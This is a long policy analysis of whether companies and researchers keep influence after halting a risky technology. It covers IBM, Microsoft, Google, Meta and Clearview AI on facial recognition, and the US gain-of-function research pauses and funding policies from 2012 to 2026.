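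The companies did keep access to broader advisory panels. In April 2022 the Commerce Department included employees of all three among the first members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. Congress had instructed the committee to set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, with facial recognition among its subjects. The companies presumably got their seats because they were large AI companies, not because of anything they had done about facial recognition. Still, a company can evidently drop a controversial product and remain a regular adviser on the wider field.

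### IBM's request for export controls

IBM's best-documented attempt to change a rule after its exit concerned exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology that companies need a license to send to certain countries. It can also require a license for sales to particular customers, such as a foreign country's security police. On July 17, 2020, the bureau asked the public whether it should add license requirements for facial recognition and other surveillance technology.

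IBM published its answer on September 11, four days before the deadline. Shepardson (2020), in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*, reported that the company wanted export controls on the systems governments would be most likely to use for mass surveillance, racial profiling and similar abuses. IBM meant one-to-many systems, and wanted to exempt one-to-one systems like those in phones and at airport gates. According to Biometric Update's *IBM calls for export controls on some facial biometrics technologies*, the controls would have covered high-resolution cameras and large-scale computing components as well as algorithms.

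IBM made two further requests, according to Digital Watch's *IBM advocates for US to limit facial recognition exports*. It wanted the bureau to revise the country groups it uses for crime-control equipment to reflect each country's human rights record. It also wanted the United States to get other governments to adopt the same controls, for instance through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum where exporting countries coordinate their export controls. Otherwise a repressive government could presumably buy a similar system elsewhere.

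The exit doesn't seem to have changed IBM's opinions much. Christopher Padilla, its vice president for government and regulatory affairs, told reporters that the request followed from the company's 2019 call for "precision regulation," according to the security trade publication Ventas de Seguridad. IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition* describes this as carefully targeting policy at legitimate concerns while promoting innovation. IBM had held that position while it was still in the market, but by September 2020 it had much less to lose if the government agreed.

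The bureau changed its policy within weeks, but not because of IBM. It already considered the risk of human rights abuses when companies wanted to export crime-control equipment, and in October 2020 it extended this policy to items it controlled for other reasons. But in July, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2020), a trade law firm, had listed a rule on human rights and crime-control licensing among the Commerce Department's plans, so the department had decided to write the rule before it heard from IBM.

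The bureau took until July 2024 to propose controls on facial recognition itself. It wanted to require export licenses for systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, along with specialized components and software. Systems that only check whether someone may unlock a device, use a car or enter a building would have been exempt. The bureau also wanted to require a license to export anything on the control list to police, prisons and similar bodies in countries under US arms embargoes, and in a few others that the government treats as sponsors of terrorism or embargoes more broadly.

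Much of this resembles what IBM had asked for four years earlier. Officials explained in the Federal Register that comments on the 2020 inquiry had informed the proposal, but they did not name IBM there. Eleven of the 22 comments they received favored controls on uses and customers instead of on listed items, so IBM was far from alone in wanting to focus on the riskiest buyers.

The distinction between identifying strangers and verifying a willing user also didn't have to come from IBM, since anyone who knew the technology would probably have suggested a similar one. Several commenters pointed out that carmakers were developing face recognition for keyless entry and ignition, and the officials specifically exempted cars. The officials were also less reassured by consent than IBM had been. They argued that there was no longer any effective difference between systems that need a person's permission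 and systems that someone can use in secret.

IBM had asked for joint action with other countries, but the bureau proposed controls that the United States would impose alone. Part of the customer-based control also depended on a power to regulate Americans' support for foreign security services, which Congress granted only in December 2022. IBM's letter may have helped, since a well-known technology company that asks for limits on its own industry makes them look more reasonable. But the documents show only that IBM was one of many participants whose views overlapped with the result.

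The proposal then stalled. The Commerce Department's fall 2024 agenda listed it among the final rules, the last stage before adoption, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The next agenda, published in 2025, was the first under the second Trump administration. The highlights in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) omit the proposal but include a companion proposal on foreign military and intelligence customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that the department also withdrew a plan to revise the list of crime-control items, but that was probably a separate project.

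The bureau's main proposed change to equipment controls was to add facial recognition systems to an entry that covers polygraphs and fingerprint equipment. That change had not taken effect by August 12, 2026, when the entry in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online version of the regulations, still didn't mention facial recognition. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the 2026 agenda listed no facial recognition rule as pending, completed or withdrawn.

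The change of government is a more likely reason for this than anything IBM did. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the bureau as relatively inactive during the administration's first year and a half, with heavy staff turnover and a retreat from some proposed restrictions. IBM probably couldn't have rescued the proposal by continuing to sell facial recognition. Human Rights Watch (2024) and other organizations that had never sold it asked for an additional control on "remote biometric identification" in their response to the 2024 proposals, but the entry for facial recognition equipment still didn't change.

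### Microsoft and Washington State's law

Microsoft had better results in its home state. On March 31, 2020, ten weeks before the three withdrawals, Governor Jay Inslee signed a law on how Washington's state and local agencies use facial recognition. The bill's main sponsor, State Senator Joe Nguyen, was a Microsoft employee, and the company publicly supported the bill.

In December 2018 Smith had published rules that he wanted legislatures to adopt. He proposed that vendors let independent testers check their services for accuracy and bias, and that trained people review decisions with serious consequences. He also proposed that police be required to get a court order before using the technology for ongoing surveillance of a particular person, except in an emergency. Washington's law similarly makes vendors provide a technical connection for independent testing, requires human review of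 important decisions, and generally requires a warrant for ongoing surveillance and real-time identification.

The evidence of influence is much stronger for Microsoft than for IBM's export request. Microsoft proposed specific provisions before the legislature acted, a legislator who worked for Microsoft introduced the bill, and the provisions became binding. They also covered technical testing, where current developers should have the greatest advantage.

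It is harder to determine whether Microsoft made the law stricter or weaker. The ACLU of Washington opposed the bill and wanted a moratorium. Microsoft weakened the state's rules if its support for the bill prevented a moratorium, but strengthened them if the legislature would otherwise have passed nothing, as in 2019. Stricter rules had support nearby, since King County, which includes Seattle and Microsoft's headquarters, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in June 2021.

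The law also suited Microsoft commercially. Microsoft had recently led NIST's one-to-many test, so it had little to fear from independent testing and could expect it to make weaker competitors look bad. The rule could still be worthwhile, since better testing would also protect people from wrongful arrest.

Microsoft's success doesn't quite show that staying in police work preserves influence, because according to Smith the company wasn't selling facial recognition to US police departments then either. But it was still selling the technology to others and had engineers who understood it. Its headquarters and political connections in the state may have mattered just as much. IBM also faced a harder setting, since it was dealing with a federal agency that had to balance human rights against trade and national security, while Microsoft was dealing with a friendly legislature in its home state.

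Microsoft's influence did not extend to Congress. Microsoft and Amazon both linked their pauses to federal legislation, which Congress did not pass. The pauses put little pressure on legislators. Those who wanted the police to have facial recognition had no reason to pass a law to bring Microsoft and Amazon back, because police departments could buy it from other suppliers.

### Whether IBM had anything to lose

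Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called IBM's exit the boldest step yet by a large technology company against the discriminatory use of facial recognition. But Biometric Update cited TechCrunch's suggestion that the facial recognition business had brought in little if any revenue, so IBM might gain more from good publicity than it lost in sales.

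The doubters have a strong case that IBM was closing a weak business and chose a good moment to announce it. IBM had stayed out of NIST's tests, its gender classifier had done badly in Buolamwini and Gebru's study, and it had been planning to leave for months. It may also have been sincere about the danger, but observers had no easy way to tell. A larger sacrifice would have been better evidence of sincerity, as would a clear promise not to return, which would have made the Home Office contract more embarrassing.

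European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, sent IBM fifteen questions about what its commitment meant and received a one-page reply. EDRi's *IBM's facial recognition* complained that the company had answered none of them and concluded that its real motive was public relations. The network already wanted strict limits, so it should have been IBM's easiest audience. Answering the questions could have earned IBM more credibility with these campaigners than its withdrawal had.

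IBM may have had more effect on its competitors. Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements within three days of the letter, and it must have been more awkward for them to say nothing once a respected company had left over the danger. But the same protests put pressure on all three companies. Civil liberties groups, employees and shareholders had been urging Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police since 2018, and Smith described Microsoft's position as one it already held. IBM probably affected the timing of the other announcements, but it's difficult to tell whether it affected anything else. The withdrawals never spread to the specialist companies that supplied much of the police market.

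Peter Fussey, a criminologist who studied the London police's trials of live facial recognition, has suggested that IBM's exit made it harder to dismiss regulation as anti-innovation. This could be true even if IBM had earned nothing from the product, because opponents of a rule often portray its supporters as people who dislike or don't understand technology, and it is difficult to portray IBM that way.

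The export inquiry is a small test of this idea, since comments closed three months after IBM's exit. Commenters still warned that broad controls on listed items could stifle innovation and harm American technological leadership. Fussey may be right that such warnings carried less weight than before, and the bureau later proposed the controls. But officials didn't mention IBM's exit when they explained why, and they tried to address the concern about innovation by keeping the controls narrow. A legislator or regulator answering the innovation argument by pointing to IBM would be better evidence for his view.

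## Google and Facebook withhold face search, and Clearview AI sells it

Face search, which names a stranger from a photograph, is a better case than IBM's exit for seeing what happens when careful developers hold back and leave a market empty. Less careful companies were already selling facial recognition to the police when IBM left the business. Google had built a face search tool by 2011, and Facebook engineers later built one too, but neither company released its tool. By 2019 the start-up Clearview AI was selling one to American police.

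Google and Facebook withheld face search but stayed in the field, so the case offers little evidence about lost expertise until 2021, when Facebook shut down a face recognition system it had already released.

### How face search works

In an ordinary one-to-many search, police usually compare a face with mug shots or driver's license photos. A face search company compares it with pictures from the web. Its software visits huge numbers of web pages, copies the photographs that contain faces and records where it found each one. When a customer uploads a picture of a stranger, the program shows the photographs with the most similar faces and links to their sources. The program can work without names because the customer can usually find the stranger's name on a linked page.

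Even an error rate of one in a million would produce about 70,000 false matches in a search of 70 billion images. Clearview therefore has to require much closer matches than a phone does to unlock, and a lookalike can still appear among the results.

Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book about Clearview, described an everyday risk in an interview with KUNC (2023). If someone bumps into a stranger on a train, the stranger could photograph them, find out who they are and insult them by name online.

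### What Google and Facebook held back

In early 2011 Google was planning a phone app that would identify people from a picture. Hartmut Neven, the engineer in charge, said it would name only people who had ticked a box to allow it, according to CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces*. That May, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company was unlikely to build a database of faces. He also predicted that another company would "cross that line," according to Newser's *Google* (2011).

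On May 31 Schmidt told a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He added that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. He said people could use it in very bad ways as well as very good ones. According to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, he had also warned that popularizing the technology might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences. Google may therefore have withheld it partly to avoid regulation.

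Google gave up less face recognition work than Schmidt's statement suggested. Within two months it bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, a face recognition company. That year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the company's software to identify about a third of the people they tested. Google Photos later began to group users' pictures by face, and in 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that this violated Illinois law. Some critics had doubted Schmidt from the start. Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quoted his statement skeptically.

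Hill reported in 2023 that Facebook had built a similar tool. In early 2017 an engineer demonstrated it to colleagues with a smartphone strapped to the brim of his cap, which spoke the names of people in the room. According to IAPP, Andrew Bosworth, who later became the company's chief technology officer, told employees in 2021 that the ability to identify someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate. Facebook had therefore postponed a decision, while Schmidt had said that Google had stopped.

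### How Clearview filled the gap

Hoan Ton-That, a programmer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to Rudolph Giuliani, founded the company that became Clearview in 2017. They needed a facial recognition algorithm and a large supply of photos of faces. Hill reported in 2020 that Clearview's engineers had derived the algorithm from academic papers. Facebook and Google had contributed to that literature, even though they withheld face search as a product. Facebook published much of the method behind DeepFace in 2014, and Google did the same for FaceNet in 2015.

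Clearview AI collected its photographs of faces from the public web, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and the payment app Venmo. Many of them had been posted by Facebook's users. Peter Thiel, then a Facebook director, invested $200,000 in the start-up in 2017.

Clearview had about 3 billion images in March 2020 (Fortune, 2020). It announced 20 billion in March 2022 and had reached 50 billion by June 2024. By fall 2026, its profile on Biometric Update advertised more than 70 billion. These figures come from the company and count images rather than people.

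Clearview said in early 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using its service. Hackers then stole its client list, which included about 2,200 organizations, though many had only tried the service. In March 2022 Clearview said it had 3,100 US law enforcement clients, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. Counting agencies overstates the size of the business, because an agency may have only a few accounts. In early 2025 Clearview had $16 million in annual recurring revenue and was still losing money.

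Clearview has since sold more to the federal government. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Customs and Border Protection signed a one-year, $225,000 deal for fifteen licenses in February 2026. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the service too. Clearview has also been testing a tool that uses a face match to look for the person's possible addresses, employers and associates.

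Others also began offering face search. By 2016 a Russian app let people photograph a stranger and search for the face on VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook, according to Tech.co's *Mass Facial Recognition Is Horrifying and in Your Future*. PimEyes, a search engine that began in Poland, sells face searches to the public. In 2024 two Harvard students connected it to Meta's camera glasses and identified strangers they passed.

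So this case supports one part of the argument for staying, that others will replace a lab that leaves. The first replacements took about five years to appear, but Google's restraint may not have caused the delay. Face recognition software improved enormously during those years, and a start-up in 2011 would have struggled to search billions of pictures accurately.

### Whether their restraint set a norm

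No large American technology company offers the public a tool for naming strangers from a photograph. Google may have helped make this a shared practice. Each company could equally be acting on its own fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, which are greater risks for a rich, famous firm than for a start-up.

Clearview didn't follow Google's example of withholding face search, but it did claim to follow Google's practice of copying public pages. Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?* reports the company's argument that collecting public photographs is no different from what Google does when it catalogs the web for its search engine. That practice was a much stronger precedent than Google's decision to withhold face search, which was a weak one because it came with no standard that anyone else had agreed to.

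After Hill exposed Clearview in January 2020, Google, Facebook and other companies demanded that it stop taking pictures from their sites, but its database kept growing.

Someone who thinks labs should stay in dangerous research might argue that Google should have launched its opt-in app, which could have got the public used to a rule of consent. That might have worked for consumer products, but it would hardly have kept Clearview out of police departments, because investigators want to identify people who would never opt in. To compete for police customers, Google would have had to drop the opt-in safeguard.

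### What did constrain Clearview

The measure with the most effect in the United States was the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois passed in 2008, before Clearview existed. It requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had pressed for the law after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt, leaving it unclear who would get their fingerprints. People can sue under the law themselves, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one.

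The ACLU and groups representing survivors of domestic violence, sex workers and others sued Clearview under this law in 2020. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed never to sell access to its database to most private companies and individuals nationwide. It also agreed to keep the database from Illinois police until 2027. It can still sell to police in other states and to federal agencies.

A separate group of lawsuits ended in a less strict settlement. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so its lawyers and the plaintiffs' lawyers agreed to give the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. Those people will get more money if Clearview's business grows. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025, although more than twenty state attorneys general had objected, partly because it didn't require Clearview to change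 what it does.

Facebook withheld face search, but it also welcomed an attempt to weaken the Illinois law. In 2016, while the company was defending itself against a suit under that law over its own face recognition, a state senator proposed an amendment that would have exempted digital photographs. Facebook said it appreciated his effort. The amendment failed, but if it had passed, the later case against Clearview would have been much harder to win.

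In Europe, privacy groups including noyb and Privacy International filed complaints against Clearview in 2021. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have since fined it a total of more than €95 million and told it to stop processing their residents' faces. Clearview has no office in the European Union (EU) and disputes the regulators' authority, so they have struggled to collect the fines or make it stop. In *60 miliard tváří*, an article for the Czech site Lupa, Julie Vlačihová calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights and says it is going badly.

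Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal found that the regulator did have jurisdiction (ICO, 2025). Clearview got permission to appeal. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company now argues an order to delete data could end its business.

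The clearest new norm is in the EU's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which means copying faces in bulk from the internet or security cameras. The European Commission's original 2021 draft had no such ban. That October, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on private face databases, citing Clearview as their example, and the Parliament later added the scraping ban to its version of the law. Campaign groups had pressed for strict limits throughout.

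Clearview, a less careful company, did replace Google and Facebook, but legislators and campaigners wrote these rules in response to its conduct. Clearview has had more success where nobody passed a rule. Congress still has not passed a general law on police face searches, and each new federal contract makes these searches a more routine part of investigations.

### Meta's shutdown and return

Facebook did release one form of face recognition. From 2010 it suggested names for people in users' photographs by comparing their faces with stored sets of numbers called templates. Illinois users sued, and in early 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement. That November the company, by then renamed Meta, said it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's templates.

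Meta cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators, but the Illinois law had already made the system very expensive. The strict law therefore came before Meta gave the system up, whereas according to the argument for leaving, stricter rules follow after a company gives something up.

The exit was also partial. Meta kept DeepFace, the software behind the system, and said it still saw uses for the technology, such as preventing fraud. In October 2024, three months after agreeing to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the old system, it announced two such uses, neither of which identifies strangers for other users. One compares faces in suspicious ads with celebrities' profile pictures to catch scams that misuse their images. The other lets users who are locked out of their accounts prove their identity with a video selfie. Meta brought both to Britain and the EU in 2025 and says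 it deletes the face data after each comparison.

Meta's plans for smart glasses came much closer to the face search tool it had withheld. In a May 2025 memo, staff described a feature called Name Tag that would identify people the wearer looked at. They wanted to launch it "during a dynamic political environment," when groups likely to object would be busy with other concerns, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*.

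In June 2026 a security researcher who publishes as Buchodi found a complete but inactive facial recognition system in the companion app for Meta's smart glasses, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. Space Daily's *Meta's smart glasses companion app was downloaded more than 50 million times* (2026) lists three AI models and a biometric database among the system's parts. Some of the code had been there since January. Meta said it was only exploring the idea, and removed the code a day after the news broke. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta denied the timing was related to the news.

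Meta announced several new models of glasses that September. *Meta Connect 2026*, a detailed list of the event's announcements, includes no face recognition. But the company hasn't ruled it out. In August it received a patent on using face recognition to pick out people in recorded video. In October Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked Meta what safety testing and human rights checks it had done on the glasses, according to Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026).

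Meta shows no sign of having been locked out of face recognition. Less than five years after the shutdown, it had nearly finished a face recognition feature for smart glasses, a harder setting than the one it had left. It had kept its software, many of its experts and its users' photographs. It had deleted a billion face templates, but it could compute new ones from the photographs. Parents and children in Illinois and California now allege that Meta did something similar, extracting face data from Facebook and Instagram photos to develop the glasses feature (Kimery, 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*). No court has ruled on the claim.

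The shutdown earned Meta little lasting credibility with privacy campaigners. EFF, a digital rights group that checked the app's code itself, points out that Meta stopped using face recognition the first time only after legal and financial consequences, and that the company won't say whether Name Tag will return. Meta didn't break a promise, because its 2021 announcement openly kept the option of using face recognition again, but that also made the announcement weak evidence of what it would do later. A binding pledge never to identify strangers, or support for a law against it, would have been more convincing.

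## Pauses in gain-of-function research on viruses

Meta and IBM each decided for themselves whether to sell face recognition, but most virologists depend on government grants, so either the scientists or their funder can stop an experiment. Both have stopped gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger ability. The dispute is over the ones that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

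Flu researchers suspended some gain-of-function experiments in 2012. The US government stopped funding a wider group of experiments in 2014 and a still wider group in 2025. Only the 2012 pause was the researchers' own choice, so it is the only direct test of whether scientists who hold back lose influence. The later pauses show what happened to scientists when someone else halted their work, and how much control a government keeps over labs it no longer funds.

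### The ferret experiments

In 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus was killing large numbers of birds. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could. Each altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people.

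Both projects received funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the common use of the term "gain of function" to the debate over these projects. Supporters expected the results to help health agencies recognize a dangerous strain in the wild. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that someone would use the published details to recreate it.

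The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose advice was not binding, to review the two papers before publication. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the board first recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after reviewing revised versions, the members voted unanimously in favor of publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the other.

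### The laboratories' own moratorium

In January 2012, between the board's two decisions, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues published a letter announcing a 60-day pause on experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on work with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. In the letter, they also defended the research as safe and important.

The pause lasted a year, and 40 scientists signed the letter that ended it in January 2013. Fouchier told reporters that all 40 had also signed the first letter, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, but Epstein counts one new name. *Transmission Studies Resume For Avian Flu*, by Fouchier, Garcia-Sastre and colleagues, lists signers from Imperial College London, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China. Because so much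 of the field joined the pause, including a leading Chinese laboratory, few qualified rivals were left to take over the work.

The signers had wanted time to explain their research and let governments review their policies. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, quotes them as saying that these aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*, they would resume work only where a government had set clear rules, and the United States, the largest funder of flu research, had not yet done so. Kawaoka therefore still had to wait after his own moratorium ended, as WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) reported.

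NIH issued the American rules four weeks later, setting seven conditions for funding this kind of H5N1 experiment. These included that the question be very important for public health and that no safer method could answer it. Epstein thinks the most important condition was that the virus could also arise by natural evolution. If it couldn't, the laboratory would be creating a threat that nobody would otherwise face. Officials above the funding agency had to approve each project. Epstein considers this framework the basis of every later US policy on such research until 2024.

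The signers remained part of the debate. At a workshop in December 2012, during the moratorium, NIH showed flu researchers a draft of the framework and asked for their comments. Three signers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, presented the decision to resume research at a press briefing.

The moratorium is only weak evidence against the idea that labs lose influence when they stop dangerous research. It covered a few experiments for one year, and the labs continued other flu research, so they had little time to lose expertise or fall behind. It also isn't clear that the moratorium led to the framework. The advisory board was reviewing the ferret papers before any scientist agreed to pause, and the controversy had already shown that the US lacked a policy. The moratorium probably gave officials time to write one without new experiments adding to the alarm.

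The flu researchers said throughout that their work should continue. By pausing it, they showed patience and perhaps respect for public opinion, but they gave nobody a reason to think the experiments were too risky. A company that gives up a product because of its danger can at least claim to believe in the danger.

### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 the best-known US government laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead, contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, and found vials of smallpox virus that should have been gone 35 years earlier. None of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to argue that such experiments were safe in good laboratories.

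Scientists divided into two groups. The Cambridge Working Group, whose best-known member was the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, which replied that the work was essential and could be done safely.

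On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped funding experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause first stopped 21 projects. NIH later let ten continue, while eight on influenza and three on MERS stayed frozen until the pause ended, *Nature* reported in December 2017. An agency head could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

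The government then did much of what the Cambridge group had asked for. It hired a private firm, Gryphon Scientific, to analyze the risks and benefits, and asked the advisory board to recommend a policy. The accidents were a big part of the reason, and the pause might have happened without the group. But the group's statement had described this sequence of steps about three months earlier. Lipsitch did not make enhanced viruses himself, so evidently a scientist could influence how the government treated this work without doing it.

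During the pause, the advisory board had 25 voting members, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. They came from microbiology and infectious disease, and from fields such as biosafety, law enforcement, national security and scientific publishing. Fifteen federal agencies also sent non-voting members. Samuel Stanley, an infectious disease researcher who was then president of Stony Brook University, chaired the board. NIH had replaced eleven long-serving members in July 2014, so several people who had judged the ferret papers lost their seats for reasons unrelated to any decision to stop research.

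The national academies, which advise the US government on science, also held public meetings in December 2014 and March 2016. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Institute of Medicine, led the organizing committee. Kawaoka spoke at the first meeting, as did Lipsitch and Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher who had lost funding to the pause. So scientists whose work the government had halted could still argue their case to the people advising on the rules, though they had no vote on the rules themselves.

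The board's recommendations of May 2016 had a large effect. Earlier rules had named particular viruses, but the board defined the research by its result, a pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The White House adopted this definition in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, issued a framework based on the definition and ended its part of the pause.

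Officials also loosened the board's proposal. The board had said that disease surveillance and vaccine production would generally need no extra review, and the White House exempted both outright. The board had also wanted to require projects to satisfy eight principles, but the health department promised only to consider them. Epstein says nobody knows whether this second change affected any decision.

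The framework covered very little research. In seven years the department reviewed four proposals. It approved two after changes, funded only the less risky part of the third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff at American institutions, 63 of 361 said their institution did work that might create an enhanced pathogen of this kind. As Epstein points out, either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most such research was escaping review.

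Both approved proposals had been frozen since 2014 and came from the laboratories that had done the ferret experiments. Fouchier and Kawaoka could return to the work after more than three years without US money for it. They had never fully left the field because, like Meta with its face recognition software, they had kept their staff and continued related research.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

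A replacement for the 2017 framework was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research." Reason (2025) reported that NIH stopped considering new grants for such work two days after the order and announced in June that it would suspend existing ones.

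The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so the projects on it were unlike the experiments that frightened people in 2011.

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It lists seven research outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening the protection a vaccine gives, or recreating an extinct pathogen. The list also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. The government will not fund a project that aims at, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes if it could also seriously harm society.

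Projects that merely could lead to one of the outcomes go through several checks. The scientist assesses the proposal and certifies the result in writing. A committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution helps write a risk assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited category. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If a funded experiment unexpectedly produces something that may meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to notice or report it can lose current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

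This goes much further than the earlier rules. The 2017 framework allowed the government to fund work on an enhanced pathogen if the expected benefits justified the risk, and the new policy forbids such funding. But the policy doesn't clearly separate forbidden research from permitted research. Its introduction rejects certain research "in any circumstance," while a footnote to the definition says that benefits for medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told the Chinese report's original source that the policy might turn out too loose or too strict. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, likewise found supporters of tighter regulation worried about the policy's vague wording.

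The policy's text sets no single starting date, although news reports gave mid-November 2026. It gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance, but its opening section allows 180 days for that guidance, until January 16, 2027. In the meantime, the 2025 suspension continues. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, confirms that flagged projects remain paused until the agency has its own requirements.

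Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy as a future change in a version that included an NIH notice of November 16. That was a day before the earlier deadline, so the list doesn't show whether NIH met it. At that point, however, the government had issued its ban but had not put the new review system into operation at NIH, and the temporary suspension was still what restricted the research.

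The policy will take full effect once the guidance and the review body exist. NIH will then lift the suspension and process the flagged projects individually. Some of the tuberculosis studies could resume if the reviewers decide that they don't meet the definition of dangerous research.

### Whether the work and the rules move abroad

Opponents of these pauses often warn that the experiments will continue in countries with weaker safeguards, and that those countries will then set the rules. This is the replacement argument, with foreign laboratories as the less careful rivals.

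There is little evidence on whether the 2014 pause moved experiments elsewhere. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, published in 2023 by CSET, a Georgetown research center, used machine learning and expert review to find relevant papers. It mapped work in many countries, so other scientists clearly could continue if Americans stopped. But it counted experiments that remove an organism's abilities as well as ones that add them, and much of this research was well outside the scope of the pause. A map of this kind can't show that the pause caused any experiments to move.

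To show that the pause drove research abroad, someone would need to count the narrow group of experiments it covered, by country, before and after 2014. A rise in China would not be enough, because Chinese biology as a whole was growing quickly in those years. The experiments would have to have moved abroad faster than ordinary virology did. The pause stopped only 21 projects at first, and ten of those were soon allowed to continue, so even a careful count might find nothing convincing.

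The experience of individual laboratories gives the replacement argument little support. Fouchier's laboratory was already outside the United States, but he depended partly on American money, and one of his projects stopped with the others. When the US government reopened funding, he and Kawaoka were still the ones proposing the work. A funder as large as the United States can also stop research in other countries, at least where scientists have no other source of money.

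The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China went on making hybrid coronaviruses with American money during the pause, because NIH had decided that it didn't cover the project. The pause didn't drive this work abroad, since the project had American funding all along. The case shows that a pause can leave risky work in place if officials define narrowly what it covers.

Foreign governments also had rules. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export license before he could publish his ferret paper, and he fought the requirement in court. But there is little sign that the pause moved rule-making out of the United States. American officials wrote the 2017 framework during the pause and a further policy in 2024. Their government controlled the largest research budget in the field, an advantage that a company leaving a market doesn't have.

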